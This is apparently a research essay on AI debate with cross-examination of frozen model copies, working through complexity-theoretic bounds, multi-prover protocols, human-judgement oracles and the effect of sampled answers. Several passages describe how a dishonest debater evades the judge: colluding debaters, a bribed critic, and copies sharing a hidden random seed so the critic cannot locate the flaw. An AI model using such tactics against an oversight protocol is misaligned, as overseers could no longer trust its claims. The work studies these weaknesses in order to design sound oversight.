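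An honest debater who knows the whole grid does not need the halving, because it could name the faulty step and the cell immediately, as the critic names a clause. The halving is carried over from ordinary debate, where the opponent makes claims one at a time and nobody knows in advance what they will be.

The writeup labels this situation "Case 1" but does not include a second case, so it does not cover copies that are evenly split on a bit or copies that refuse to give a value.

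For the argument to cover NEXP as well as EXP, the first row must include a witness chosen by the dishonest debater. The honest debater then has no single correct run to compare with the opponent's grid. But if the original claim is false, the machine rejects every witness, so any grid that ends in acceptance must contain a faulty step. An honest debater who knows the grid can find that step, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

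### Why questioning one side cannot go beyond NEXP

The clause protocol proves only half of the claimed equality between cross-examination and NEXP. The other half, the upper bound, is fairly easy to prove if the judge and critic question only the claimant and the critic knows the claimant's answer table.

Once the claimant's state is saved, the rest of the debate is a game in which the two debaters exchange a polynomial number of bits, m. The judge then questions the copies and picks a winner in polynomial time. The right answer is yes exactly when some table lets the claimant win this game against every strategy of the critic.

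A nondeterministic machine can guess the table, as in the proof for a single fixed oracle, and then search the game. On the claimant's turns, it looks for at least one message that leads to a win, and on the critic's turns, it checks that every possible message still leaves the claimant winning. The exchange can go at most 2ᵐ ways, and for each one the machine runs the judge and looks up the judge's questions in the guessed table. The search takes exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP. In the 2⁴⁰ example, the critic's clause number is the only message, and the search tries all 2⁴³ clauses with three look-ups each, or about 26 trillion in total.

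The proof also works if the debate freezes the claimant at several moments. Each saved state may depend on the messages sent before it, so the machine guesses a separate table for every possible exchange up to each of those moments. There are exponentially many exchanges and each table has exponentially many entries, so the total number of entries is still exponential.

Whether the critic knows the table matters because, in the search, the critic's messages can depend on it. A critic who couldn't see the table might lose to a claimant whose table is flawed, and the search would then give the wrong result for that debate.

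Computer scientists found a more general version of this limit long before AI debate. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studies two players with unlimited computing power who make opposite claims to a polynomial-time referee. It includes the case of a player with imperfect recall, who has to act in later rounds with little or no memory of earlier ones. Frozen copies that each answer one question amount to such a player.

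*Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) reports that these games settle exactly the problems in NEXP when the player arguing for "yes" has imperfect recall and its opponent remembers everything it has seen. If both players see and remember everything, the games settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

In these games, the opponent does not need to know the answer table. Each player picks a complete strategy at random before the game, without seeing the other's choice. The result holds even if a true claim must win with probability at least 2/3 and a false one with probability at most 1/3. Having the critic name a single clause would not generally achieve this gap, because a critic who cannot see the table may name the wrong clause, so the referee needs a stronger test.

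### What the protocol assumes

The proof for the clause protocol relies on five assumptions:

1. The claimant's state is fixed before the critic names a clause.
2. Each copy answers one question and learns nothing about the others.
3. The same question always gets the same answer.
4. The critic knows the answer table.
5. Both debaters play as well as possible and have unlimited computing power.

If the debate saves the claimant's state only after the critic names a clause, the copies can tailor their answers to that clause. Any single clause is easy to make true, so the claimant wins whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

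Changing the rules of the debate would not help much. If the judge tosses no coins and the critic has made its last move, the claimant can work out which questions the judge will ask, because the messages so far determine the first question and each answer determines the next. The copies therefore answer just as the claimant would in an open debate. This leaves a short game in which both sides see everything, so the backtracking search for ordinary debate still works, and such a debate can settle only problems in PSPACE.

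Memory has a similar effect. Suppose the debate freezes the claimant in time, but one copy answers all three questions and remembers them. The copy has not seen the clause number, but by the third question it knows all three variables. If only one clause uses those variables, the copy can identify that clause and choose its last answer to make the clause true.

This trick fails on the small formula with eight clauses. All eight use the same variables, so the questions do not reveal which clause the critic chose. A critic who knows how the copy responds to each sequence of questions can still pick the clause that the copy's answers will make false.

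Memory brings the limit back down to PSPACE, although it does not let the copy defend every false claim. The copy's answers depend only on the questions it has heard, so we can treat the critic's hidden choice as coming last. The claimant can win if for every first question there is an answer such that for every second question there is an answer, and so on, until every clause that would have led to those questions comes out true. This is a polynomially long chain of "for all" and "there exists", as in ordinary debate. The chain does not describe separate copies, because a copy that hears only the third question cannot adjust its answer to fit the first two.

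A critic who doesn't know the table may miss a flaw that exists. If the claimant picks an assignment at random in the eight-clause formula, the critic has a one-in-eight chance of naming the false clause. With 2⁴³ clauses and one flaw, a critic who questioned copies about a million random clauses would have only about one chance in nine million of finding it.

Barnes and colleagues assume that the critic has this knowledge because the two debaters are copies, so each knows everything the other knows. But the copies may learn different things if each works on its own side of the argument. Even if the critic can run the claimant's program on any question, it may lack the computing power to find the false clause.

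For human players, who cannot be copied, Barnes and colleagues suggest supplying this knowledge through "good-faith backtracking". If an answer surprises the questioner, the players return to the round the question was about, the player who answered confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there. Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, both players could predict all the answers they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that this could take exponentially long, although players who cooperate might finish quickly. In the 2⁴⁰ example, a critic who learned one entry per replay might need about a trillion replays to learn the whole table.

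### What it means to reach NEXP

The claim that debate "reaches" NEXP means that the right side wins when both debaters play as well as possible. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* defines a proposal as accessing a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has a polynomial-time strategy under which any optimal model gives the right answer. The human must know that the model is optimal but need not be able to check the answer alone. Without the assumption of optimal play, ordinary debate reaches only NP.

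In the clause protocol, the three answers alone are very weak evidence for the claim, because a claimant who answers at random makes any given clause with three different variables true with probability 7/8. A true clause supports the claim only because a capable critic could have chosen any of the 8.8 trillion clauses and would have chosen a false one if it existed.

A false clause proves that this claimant's assignment fails, but another assignment might still satisfy the formula. The judge can conclude that the formula is unsatisfiable only if the claimant would have found a satisfying assignment, and answered from it, if one existed.

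## Why use an opponent when non-communicating provers already reach NEXP?

Provers who cannot communicate reach NEXP only if the judge can express the rule it is checking as algebra. This is possible for a succinct formula, because a small circuit specifies the whole rule, but nobody can do this for human judgement. A debate about what a person would approve of therefore needs another way to find flaws, such as an opponent.

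### One changed entry, ten thousand differences

Without a critic to name the false clause, a judge picking clauses at random would almost never find it. Babai and colleagues avoid this search by asking for a much larger answer table, in which changing one entry of the assignment changes nearly all the other entries.

An assignment to four variables, named 00, 01, 10 and 11, might make 00 and 11 true and the other two false. If 1 stands for true, 0 for false, and x₁ and x₂ for the two bits of the name, the polynomial 1 − x₁ − x₂ + 2x₁x₂ gives the right value for all four variables. It also has values at points that are not names, such as 23 at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5.

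To keep the numbers small, the judge works modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. Because 101 is prime, the 101 possible remainders form a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The larger table lists the polynomial's value at all 101 × 101 = 10,201 points.

This polynomial is multilinear, meaning that its values lie on a straight line when one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Every assignment has exactly one multilinear polynomial that fits it. If variable 11 becomes false, the polynomial becomes 1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₁x₂, which differs from the original by x₁x₂. That difference is zero only where x₁ or x₂ is zero, so the two larger tables agree at 201 points and differ at 10,000. A judge comparing them at one random point would notice the change 98% of the time, compared with 25% if the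 judge picked from the original four entries.

Longer names need a larger field. Two different multilinear polynomials in 40 variables agree on at most 40/p of the points in a field with p elements, which is about 0.004% when p is around a million.

The judge also has to express the clauses as polynomials. It replaces "and" with multiplication and "not v" with 1 − v, and builds "or" from these two. The clause "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" is then violated exactly when (1 − x) × y × (1 − z) equals 1. For x = 5, y = 7 and z = 9, the same expression equals 224, or 22 modulo 101. The judge can't tell from this number whether the clause is true, but the protocol requires the judge to be able to calculate it.

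Babai and colleagues combine all the clauses into one short logical formula. Its inputs are the names of three variables, the values the table gives them, and extra bits that describe the clause and the computation that recognises it. The formula is true if the inputs describe no clause on the list, or if the three values satisfy the clause described. An assignment therefore satisfies every clause exactly when the formula is true for all names and extra bits. *Non-Locality and Zero-Knowledge MIPs* (2019) uses the name Oracle-3-SAT for the problem of deciding whether such an assignment exists. Every NEXP problem can be translated into it.

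### Testing the larger table

Dishonest provers could fill the larger table with numbers that fit no multilinear polynomial. To test for this, the judge picks a random line, along which one coordinate varies and the others stay fixed, and asks for the values at a few random points on it. In the small example, fixing x₂ at 5 turns the polynomial into 9x₁ − 4, so the entries for x₁ = 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 14 and 23, rising by 9 each time. The judge rejects if the values on any line it tests do not change at a constant rate.

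A few altered entries would probably escape this test. But Babai and colleagues prove that a table with a good chance of passing must agree with some multilinear polynomial at all but a small share of its points. This is enough because the judge's later questions go to random points, so they rarely hit an altered entry.

The proof builds up from lines to planes and then to higher-dimensional spaces. If a function is nearly linear along nearly all lines, and nearly multilinear on a fair share of the slices through a space, then the slices can be pasted together into one multilinear function that nearly matches the original on the whole space. Each pasting adds some error, which could accumulate over many dimensions. Another lemma prevents this by showing that, when the original is nearly linear along nearly all lines, a multilinear function that matches it on a fair part of the space must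 match it on almost all of the space.

The test takes polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. With the constants in the published proof and 40-bit names, the judge needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ questions to be nearly 99% sure that the table is more than 90% right. That is 30,000 times the number of variables in the assignment, so reading the assignment would be quicker. But the number of questions grows only as the sixth power of the name's length. For 400-bit names, the judge needs about 3.3 × 10²² questions, while the assignment has more than 10¹²⁰ entries. Mario Szegedy soon found a more efficient test.

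### Checking a sum too long to add up

Substituting the table's values into the formula for the clauses gives a polynomial that should be zero for every combination of 0s and 1s. There are exponentially many combinations, so the judge cannot check them one by one. Instead, a prover states the sum of the polynomial's values over all the combinations, and the judge checks that sum with the sum-check protocol.

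Take the polynomial g = x₁x₂ + 2x₃, again modulo 101. Over the eight combinations of 0s and 1s, its values add up to 10. An honest prover can convince the judge of this as follows:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open as X, adds up over the other two, and sends the result, 2X + 4. At X = 0 and X = 1 this gives 4 and 6, which the judge checks add up to 10.
2. The judge picks a random number for x₁, say 7. Since 2 × 7 + 4 = 18, the remaining sum should be 18. The prover leaves x₂ open and sends 14X + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 16, and these add up to 18.
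3. The judge picks 20 for x₂, which gives 282, or 80 modulo 101. The prover sends 2X + 39, whose values are 39 and 41, and these add up to 80.
4. The judge picks 50 for x₃, which gives 139, or 38 modulo 101. It then calculates g(7, 20, 50) for itself and gets 240, which is also 38, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims the total is 11. It cannot send 2X + 4, because those values add up to 10, so it has to send a different line, such as 3X + 4. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet only at X = 0. Unless the judge picks 0, the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. If the judge picks 7, for example, the prover must claim the remaining sum is 25, when it is really 18.

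The prover has one such chance to escape in each of the three rounds, so the false total goes undetected with probability at most 3/101, or about 3%. *From IP=PSPACE to NP=PCP(log, 1)* (Apon) explains that a prover who starts cheating has to keep cheating until all that remains is an expression the judge can check. For a polynomial in m variables with degree at most d in each, the bound is dm divided by the size of the field, so the judge can make the risk as small as it likes by using a larger field.

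The judge saves little by using three rounds to avoid adding eight values, but with 120 variables it needs 120 rounds instead of 2¹²⁰ additions.

To check the clauses, the judge also has to make sure that violations cannot cancel out. For example, 101 violations worth 1 each add up to zero modulo 101. Babai and colleagues originally used whole numbers and squared every value, so that the total is zero only if every value is. For finite fields, they have the judge pick a random number α from a field with more than twice as many elements as there are combinations, then multiply each value by a different power of α. If any value is not zero, at most half of the choices of α make the weighted total zero.

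In the last step of the sum-check, the judge needs the value of the whole expression at one random point. It reads three entries from the table and calculates the rest from the formula. Two separated provers can serve as both the table and the prover who states the sums, with the repeated-question check replacing an oracle.

*Lecture 9* (Kopparty and Park, 2017) gives a version without the conversation. A polynomial P is zero for every combination of 0s and 1s exactly when it can be written as a sum of terms (Yᵢ² − Yᵢ) × Pᵢ, one for each variable Yᵢ. Each bracket is zero when Yᵢ is 0 or 1. The prover adds the values of the Pᵢ to the table, and the judge tests that these values come from low-degree polynomials and checks the equation at a random point.

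Neither version requires anyone to find the false clause or to be honest. Provers who agree beforehand on the best possible deception still fail with high probability. The judge learns that the assignment violates some clause without learning which one.

### Human judgement has no formula

The sum-check ended with the judge calculating g(7, 20, 50). This was easy because the judge had a formula for g, and a formula made of additions and multiplications can be evaluated at any numbers. But a person can only judge an actual message, made of 0s and 1s, so they can't judge one whose second bit is 20.

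Aaronson and Wigderson, in *Algebrization*, locate the difficulty in this last step. Until then, the prover does nearly all the computation and the judge doesn't use its formula. If the formula includes calls to an oracle, such as a person's judgement, the judge needs the oracle's value at points that are not messages. They prove that Babai and colleagues' theorem still holds if the judge can consult a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle to such points.

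Every person's judgements have such an extension mathematically, but for 100-bit messages, calculating one of its values generally means adding up 2¹⁰⁰ weighted judgements. Aaronson and Wigderson describe an observation by Juma and colleagues that the multilinear extension's value at the point where every coordinate is ½, multiplied by the number of possible messages, equals the number of messages the person approves. In the four-variable example, the value at (½, ½) is ½, and 4 × ½ gives the two true variables. For 100-bit messages, giving this value would amount to counting one's approvals among 2¹⁰⁰ messages, which no person could do in a single answer.

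If the judge asked the provers for the extension and tested it for multilinearity, they could pass by supplying the extension for an imaginary person who disagrees with the real one about a single message, since that extension is also multilinear. The judge can compare it with the real person only on actual messages, and a randomly chosen message would almost never be the one on which they disagree.

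Fortnow and colleagues proved that no protocol can avoid this difficulty for every oracle. They constructed an oracle for which some problem in co-NP has no multi-prover protocol, even though the judge and all the provers can consult the oracle. A problem is in co-NP if its no-answers have short proofs. Here the problem is to decide whether the oracle answers yes to every string of length n. If the oracle is a person's judgment, this means deciding whether the person would approve every possible message of that length, and one message they would reject proves that the answer is no.

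Suppose a judge consults the person about at most a million 100-bit messages in any run. Consider first a person who approves everything, so the right answer is yes. If the protocol works, some provers must convince the judge in nearly every run. There are more than 10³⁰ possible messages, so at least one comes up in fewer than one run in 10²⁴.

If we replace this person with one who rejects only that message, the right answer changes to no, but the provers can give the same answers as before. In nearly every run, the judge doesn't ask about the rejected message, so it sees no difference and accepts. Fortnow and colleagues repeat this argument for every possible judge, using a different message length each time, and combine the results into one oracle on which every judge fails.

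Adding more provers does not help, because none of them has a reason to mention the rejected message. A single opponent who wants the claim to fail will name the message, and the judge can then refute the claim by asking the person about it. This requires only one move of ordinary debate, without frozen copies.

Fortnow and colleagues built their oracle to make provers fail, but Hartmanis, Håstad and colleagues (1992) proved that such failures are typical. For almost all oracles, meaning with probability one if each answer is chosen at random, some co-NP problems have no interactive proof with one prover or with several. Fortnow warns in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* against reading much into random oracles, which contain a lot of information that a problem can be designed to exploit. Human judgement is not random, and it may have regularities that a protocol could use.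 The theorems rule out protocols that work whatever the person's judgements are.

### What an opponent adds

In complexity theory, a result relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that separated provers reach NEXP does not relativise. In 2025, Irving and the alignment team at UK AISI argued that this matters for safety because a human supervisor is like an oracle. Chen and colleagues quote the team's conclusion that, to be relevant to AI safety, "an interactive proof result must relativize".

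Irving compared what a polynomial-time judge needs in each case:

| Class | If the rule can be written as a formula | If the rule may consult any oracle |
|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One prover, who may be dishonest | Two competing provers |
| NEXP | Two provers who cannot communicate, and who may be working together | Two competing provers whose copies can be questioned |

Ordinary debate relativises because the debaters' moves are actual bits. When the debate ends, the judge applies its rule once to the bits in the transcript. If the rule calls for a person's opinion of some text, the person can read that text in the transcript.

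The clause protocol relativises for the same reason, although its formula needs a new kind of clause. Fortnow describes clauses of the form "x is true, or y is true, or z is true, or the oracle says yes to the string v₁v₂…vₖ", in which any part may be negated. Such clauses can describe a computation that consults a person, and translating the computation into a formula does not require consulting the person.

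The critic still names one clause. The judge asks a separate copy for each of x, y, z and the k bits of the string, shows the string to the person, and checks whether the clause is true. At eight bits per character, a 200-character question takes 1,600 bits, so the judge would question 1,603 copies and consult the person once. The rest of the proof is the same whatever the person's judgements are.

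This works only if every question to the person has polynomial length. An exponential-time computation could write out a text of 2¹⁰⁰ characters and query whether the person approves of it. The judge could not collect that text from the copies or show it to anyone. If the correct result depended only on the person's opinion of that text, then with any opponent or set of copies, the judge would behave the same way whether the opinion was yes or no, and would be wrong in one of the two cases.

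Aaronson and Wigderson use a separate notation for exponential-time machines restricted to polynomial-length questions. They prove that formulas with oracle calls capture all of NEXP under this restriction. With a human oracle, the clause protocol therefore reaches this restricted form of NEXP. The restriction matters little for supervising AI, since nobody could read a text of 2¹⁰⁰ characters.

Fortnow raises a related objection to the theorem he proved with Rompel and Sipser. In that theorem, the judge can ask the oracle only about strings of polynomial length, although the provers' table is exponentially long and could describe much longer strings. He calls this way of consulting the oracle "almost surely the wrong one", but adds that a small change to the proof makes the theorem hold even if the judge can ask about exponentially long strings. The limit on the judge's questions therefore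 does not fully explain the weakness of separated provers.

The drawback of using an opponent is that the judge must rely on the critic to expose false claims. Separated provers cannot make the judge accept a false claim, except with small probability, even if they all want to. In the clause protocol, two debaters who work together can do so easily, because the judge accepts whenever the critic names a true clause. The protocol therefore assumes that the game is zero-sum, so the critic gains exactly what the claimant loses, and that the critic plays optimally. A bribed or careless critic leaves a false claim standing, although even a bad critic cannot make a true claim lose.

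Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models with the right incentives and equal abilities, one of which tells the truth. They find the assumption of truthfulness especially worrying. Cross-examination does not weaken these assumptions. It gives an honest critic better evidence to show the judge but gives a dishonest one no reason to use it.

Irving presented the demand for relativising results as a heuristic, partly because he had no exact definition of a non-relativising result in this setting. He would welcome a safety protocol that broke the rule, and thought someone might find one, since methods that do not relativise are often stronger. The rule also applies only when something like a person does the checking; if a program can do it, the algebraic methods remain available. Relativising is also not enough to make a protocol useful, because an oracle for human judgement represents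 the limits of human intuition but not those of the machines.

### One prover and a person to consult

The single-prover protocols of Chen and colleagues still use the human oracle but have no opponent. They cover only polynomial-size computations, so they do not provide another way to reach NEXP.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no single-prover protocol of this kind works for every computation. If the result depends on every one of the person's answers being right, the judge has to check them all and saves no work.

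This is why they require the computation to be robust, which they measure by the share ε of answers that can be wrong without changing the result. In their most efficient protocol for this case, the prover commits to its list of questions and answers with a short cryptographic fingerprint, then proves that some list with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The judge then picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and asks the person whether those answers are right.

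If ε is 1%, the judge checks 200 answers, whether the computation used ten thousand answers or ten million. When more than 1% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all 200 checks miss them is about 13%, and repeating the protocol reduces this chance. The guarantee holds only against provers limited to polynomial time, because a more powerful one could forge the fingerprint. The paper also gives protocols secure against provers with unlimited computing power, but they need more communication and, when questions depend on earlier answers, more consultations.

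Another protocol from Chen and colleagues drops robustness and needs only one consultation, but the oracle must be a low-degree polynomial that the judge can consult at any point of a finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The judge picks a random field point and checks that the oracle maps the first polynomial's value at that point to the second's. A database can be extended to a polynomial of this kind, and they suggest the web as an example. If the oracle is a person, requiring such a polynomial brings back the difficulty with g(7, 20, 50).

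Robustness is the more plausible condition for human judgement. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes, so a result that would change if a few of their answers did means little. A designer could add redundancy by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority. The paper leaves open which realistic tasks would then be robust enough.

Their opening example, a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct, shows how demanding the robustness condition can be. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and five people judge each one, giving 5,000 answers. Even if the five always agree, changing three answers about one passage reverses the majority on that passage and therefore the verdict on the contract. The computation is therefore robust only for ε below 3/5,000, and the judge would have to check more than 3,300 answers. Having one person read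 all 1,000 passages once would take less human effort, and an opponent who knew of a bad passage would only have to name it.

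## What happens when the copy's answers are sampled?

Sampling the copies' answers doesn't weaken a judge who picks checks at random, and a critic who knows each answer's probability can still expose a false claim. The serious problem arises when the copies make the same random choices and the critic doesn't know them. Sampling can also make an honest debater lose.

A language model normally computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and then draws one at random. Two copies with the same saved state can therefore answer "true" and "false" to the same question. The answer depends on the saved state s, the question q and some random numbers r, so there is no answer table until r is fixed. The calculations below extend the clause protocol and do not come from published work, except where a source is cited.

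### Independent samples as a random table

Suppose each copy draws its own random numbers and the judge asks each question only once. The judge then sees the same answers with the same probabilities whether a copy draws each answer on the spot or reads it from a table of answers drawn beforehand for every possible question. The copies therefore behave like a fixed table picked at random.

A random choice among tables can't fool the judge more often than the best single table can. In the four-vertex example, every colouring passes a random edge test with probability at most 5/6, so any random mixture of colourings does too. Copies that pick each colour at random do worse, because the two ends of an edge match a third of the time, compared with a sixth for the best fixed colouring.

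This no longer holds if the judge asks the same question twice within a test. Suppose the judge checks all six edges and uses fresh copies for each, so that three different copies colour each vertex. No fixed table could pass, but the copies could if they always called the first three vertices red, blue and green and drew the fourth vertex's colour at random each time. The fourth vertex would then clash with each of the others a third of the time, so all six edges would pass with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%.

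The judge can prevent this by writing down the first answer for each vertex and reusing it. Repeating a whole random test with fresh copies is also safe, because each run has its own random table and catches the false claim with probability at least 1/6.

### A critic who knows the odds

In the clause protocol, the critic has to name a clause before the copies draw their answers, so it has no table of answers to consult. But if it knows how likely the copies are to answer "true" for each variable, it can make a table of the likelier values, breaking ties either way. This majority table is an assignment, so if the formula is unsatisfiable, the table violates at least one clause, and the critic names one.

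Each of the three copies gives the majority value with probability at least 1/2. They sample their answers independently, so with probability at least 1/8 all three give the majority value and the clause is false. If the judge repeats the check 35 times with fresh copies, 105 in total, a false claim passes every time with probability at most (7/8)³⁵, or about 0.9%.

No critic can guarantee more than a 1/8 chance of finding a false clause. In the formula with all eight clauses on three variables, if every copy answers by tossing a fair coin, each clause is false with probability 1/8.

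Barnes and colleagues likewise assume that the honest debater knows "what distribution over answers" to expect from inconsistent copies. The majority table extends their argument to evenly split copies, since the critic may choose either value. The critic must still know the odds. Questioning a few dozen copies would give a fair estimate of the odds for one variable, but a formula may have a trillion variables.

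Setting the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always gives the most likely answer, should make the copies answer directly from the majority table. In practice, some variation remains.

The guarantee weakens quickly as a check needs more answers. In the earlier example, consulting a person about a 200-character text took 1,603 answers. If every copy answers by coin toss, the chance that all the answers match the majority table is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰³, and no feasible number of repetitions would help.

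The judge can deal with this by asking two copies each question and ruling against the claimant if any pair of answers differs or the answers make the clause false. Let P be the probability that one full set of answers matches the majority table.

1. If the less likely answer to a question has probability e, two copies agree on that question with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). Since e is at most 1/2, this is no more than 1 − e, the probability that one copy gives the majority answer. Multiplying over all the questions, every pair agrees with probability at most P.
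2. Every pair agrees on the majority answer with probability P². In that case the clause is false and the claimant loses.
3. The claimant can escape only if every pair agrees and at least one pair agrees on a minority answer. The probability of this is at most P − P², which is never more than 1/4.

Four rounds reduce the chance of escape to at most 1/256, however many answers each check needs. For an ordinary three-variable clause, this takes 24 copies instead of 105.

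### A seed the critic cannot see

Barnes and colleagues noticed that cross-examination rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, in which teammates lose unless they both play the same move. They thought this game had no equilibrium. Their example assumes that teammates cannot coordinate in secret, but a shared seed, a random string that all the copies hold, would let them do so.

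For any given seed, the copies answer from one fixed table, but a critic who doesn't know the seed doesn't know which table. In the four-vertex example, the claimant can use the seed to choose which two vertices share a colour. The six edges are then equally likely to be the bad one, so the critic names it with probability 1/6, whereas a critic who knew the colouring would name it every time.

In a large problem, the critic may have almost no chance of finding the constraint that the answers violate. Suppose a problem has a chain of 2⁴⁰ implications, each saying that if one variable is true, the next is too. The first variable must be true and the last must be false, so no assignment satisfies all the constraints. The claimant uses the seed to pick a random point in the chain, and its copies answer "true" up to that point and "false" after it. Only one implication is then false, and a critic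 who has to guess has one chance in 1.1 trillion of naming it.

Knowing the odds for each variable doesn't help. The two variables in the middle of the chain are each true about half the time. If the copies drew their answers independently, the first would be true and the second false about a quarter of the time, which would expose the claim. With a shared seed, this happens only if the seed picks that exact point in the chain.

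Ordinary sampling software could produce this pattern without the debater planning it. Suppose the software uses the seed to draw a number u between 0 and 1, and returns "true" whenever the model gives "true" a probability above u. If every copy uses the same u, and the probability of "true" falls steadily from 1 to 0 along the chain, the answers switch from "true" to "false" at one random point.

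### Finding a flaw by asking

A critic that cannot see the seed can still question copies that hold it, since they all answer from the same table. The critic first asks about the middle variable of the chain. The false implication is in the second half if the answer is "true" and in the first half if it is "false". By repeatedly halving the chain this way, the critic narrows 2⁴⁰ implications down to one in forty questions. It uses two more questions to check the ends of the chain, in case the table breaks the rule there instead.

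Many formulas do not allow such a short search. In *Search problems in the decision tree model*, Lovasz, Naor and colleagues (1991) studied search by counting only how many entries of an assignment a searcher has to read. They showed that any search problem in this model can be rewritten as a search for a false clause. They also proved that there can be arbitrarily large gaps between the numbers of entries needed to confirm a proposed solution, to find one using random choices, and to find one without random choices. In the clause protocol, three entries are enough to confirm a flaw, but a critic who doesn't know the table may have to read vastly more to find it.

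Göös and Pitassi (2013), in *Communication Lower Bounds via Critical Block Sensitivity*, worked out how large the gap is for two kinds of formula. One resembles a long argument in which the starting statements are true, every other statement is true if the statements it rests on are true, and yet the conclusion is false. In the simplest example, the chain, each statement rests on one other. When statements rest on several others, some arguments with n statements require about √n questions.

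The other kind concerns a network in which every link carries a 0 or a 1. Each node is labelled "odd" or "even", and the number of 1s on its links must match its label. An odd number of nodes are labelled "odd", which makes it impossible to match every label. Adding up the 1s at every node counts each link twice, so the total is always even, but matching every label would make it odd. In a triangle where every node is labelled "odd", for example, putting a 1 on only one link gives the nodes at its ends one 1 each and leaves the third node with none.

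The critic has to find an unsatisfied node. It can divide the network in half, read all the links between the halves to work out which half contains an odd number of unsatisfied nodes, and then divide that half again. For the first division, it has to read two links in a ring, about √n in a square grid of n nodes, and a number proportional to n in an expander, a sparse network where every part has many links to the rest.

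Göös and Pitassi proved that no cleverer method avoids this cost. On a strong enough expander, even a searcher who makes random choices needs about n/log n questions. Lovasz and colleagues had announced a weaker bound of about n^(1/3). Ignoring constant factors, the number of questions needed for a formula with 2⁴⁰ statements or nodes is as follows:

| Formula | Questions needed to find a flaw |
|---|---|
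| Chain of implications | 40 |
| Argument whose statements rest on several others, in the hardest cases studied | 1 million |
| Odd-and-even requirements on a square grid | 1 million |
| Odd-and-even requirements on a strong expander | at least 27 billion |

Some expanders follow rules simple enough for a small circuit to list any node's links, so the same difficulty arises in succinct formulas. There, a critic who asks a polynomial number of questions has almost no chance of finding the flaw. If one search found it with probability p, the critic could repeat the search about 1/p times with new random choices and would recognise the flaw on finding it. Together, these searches must use at least about n/log n questions, so p is at most about the number of questions in one search divided by n/log n. With 2¹⁰⁰ nodes and a million questions, p is below one in 10²², again ignoring constants.

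These bounds show that every search method does badly on some table, though the table might differ between methods. The critic and claimant are playing a zero-sum game, so by the minimax theorem, there is a single probability distribution over tables that is this hard for every method. A claimant with a hidden seed can draw its table from that distribution.

*Searching for Falsified Clause in Random (log n)-CNFs is Hard* (2025) shows that the search is also hard for random formulas with about log n variables in each clause. In its setting, two parties each know part of the assignment and have to find a false clause by talking to each other. If a few questions were enough to find one, the parties could ask and answer them in a short conversation.

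### Honest mistakes

An honest claimant's copies may also give different answers because some answers are wrong. Suppose each answer is independently wrong 1% of the time. If one wrong answer is enough to fail a check, about 3% of three-answer checks and 63% of hundred-answer checks will fail.

The clause protocol tolerates wrong answers better, because a wrong answer matters only if it makes the clause false. The critic's best choice is a clause with only one true part, which the sampled answers make false about 1% of the time. But if the judge runs the check 35 times and rules against the claimant after a single failure, an honest claimant loses about 29% of debates. Asking in pairs isn't much better, because over four rounds the answers in at least one of the 12 pairs disagree about 21% of the time.

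The judge can reduce these losses by asking five copies each question and taking the majority answer. The majority is wrong only if at least three copies are wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 questions, so about 0.1% of checks that use a hundred answers fail. Voting doesn't weaken the guarantee against false claims, because the vote still gives the copies' more likely answer at least half the time.

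For a three-variable clause, the judge can also run the check 100 times and rule against the claimant only if the clause comes out false at least five times. The judge would then wrongly reject a true claim with a 1% error rate in about 0.3% of debates. It would wrongly accept a false claim, whose clause comes out false at least an eighth of the time, in less than 0.4%.

Protocols that ask many questions require a lower error rate per answer. The test for multilinear tables needed about 3.3 × 10¹⁶ questions for 40-bit names and rejected the table after a single bad line. If one answer in a trillion were wrong, an honest prover would still give about 33,000 wrong answers.

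Brown-Cohen and colleagues build randomness into the debate because people asked the same question don't always agree. One debater states the probability that a person would say yes at each step, and the other can challenge that number. The judge then asks people the question repeatedly and compares their answers with the stated probability. They prove that the correct side wins with probability at least 3/5, so reducing the error to 1% requires taking the majority verdict of about 130 debates.

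The protocol also uses the copies to generate the fair random number it needs at every step. Each debater asks a copy of the other for a number between 0 and 1, and they keep the fractional part of the sum. The result is uniformly random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. This requires the copies to be unpredictable, the opposite of what the clause protocol requires.

Tolerating this randomness requires many human answers. How many depends on K, which limits how much the outcome can change when people's probabilities change slightly. Even with K equal to 1 and the published constants, the judge must collect about 20 million answers to settle one challenge.

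None of these methods corrects a mistake that most copies share. If each copy is wrong about a particular question 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding more copies raises the error rate further. Rephrasing the question, as Chen and colleagues suggest for human answers, may help if the wording caused the mistake. But it also gives a dishonest claimant another table entry, which can hold a different answer.

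A low average error rate is little protection, because the critic chooses where to look. If one entry in a million is wrong in a table of 2⁴⁰ entries, there are about a million wrong entries. A random check of three answers would include a wrong one about three times in a million, but a critic who knows the table can pick one every time. The honest claimant therefore needs a low error rate on every clause the critic could name. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the similar problem of whether debate can still work if the human judge is wrong about some limited set of questions, or makes arbitrary errors on a random set.

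The OpenAI rules make the honest debater's task even harder by letting the questioner put the same question to ten copies and show only one answer. If each copy has a 1% error rate, at least one of the ten answers will be wrong about 10% of the time. A questioner who tries 100 different questions this way can expect to find about ten wrong answers to quote. If any contradiction lost the debate, an honest debater would almost always lose.

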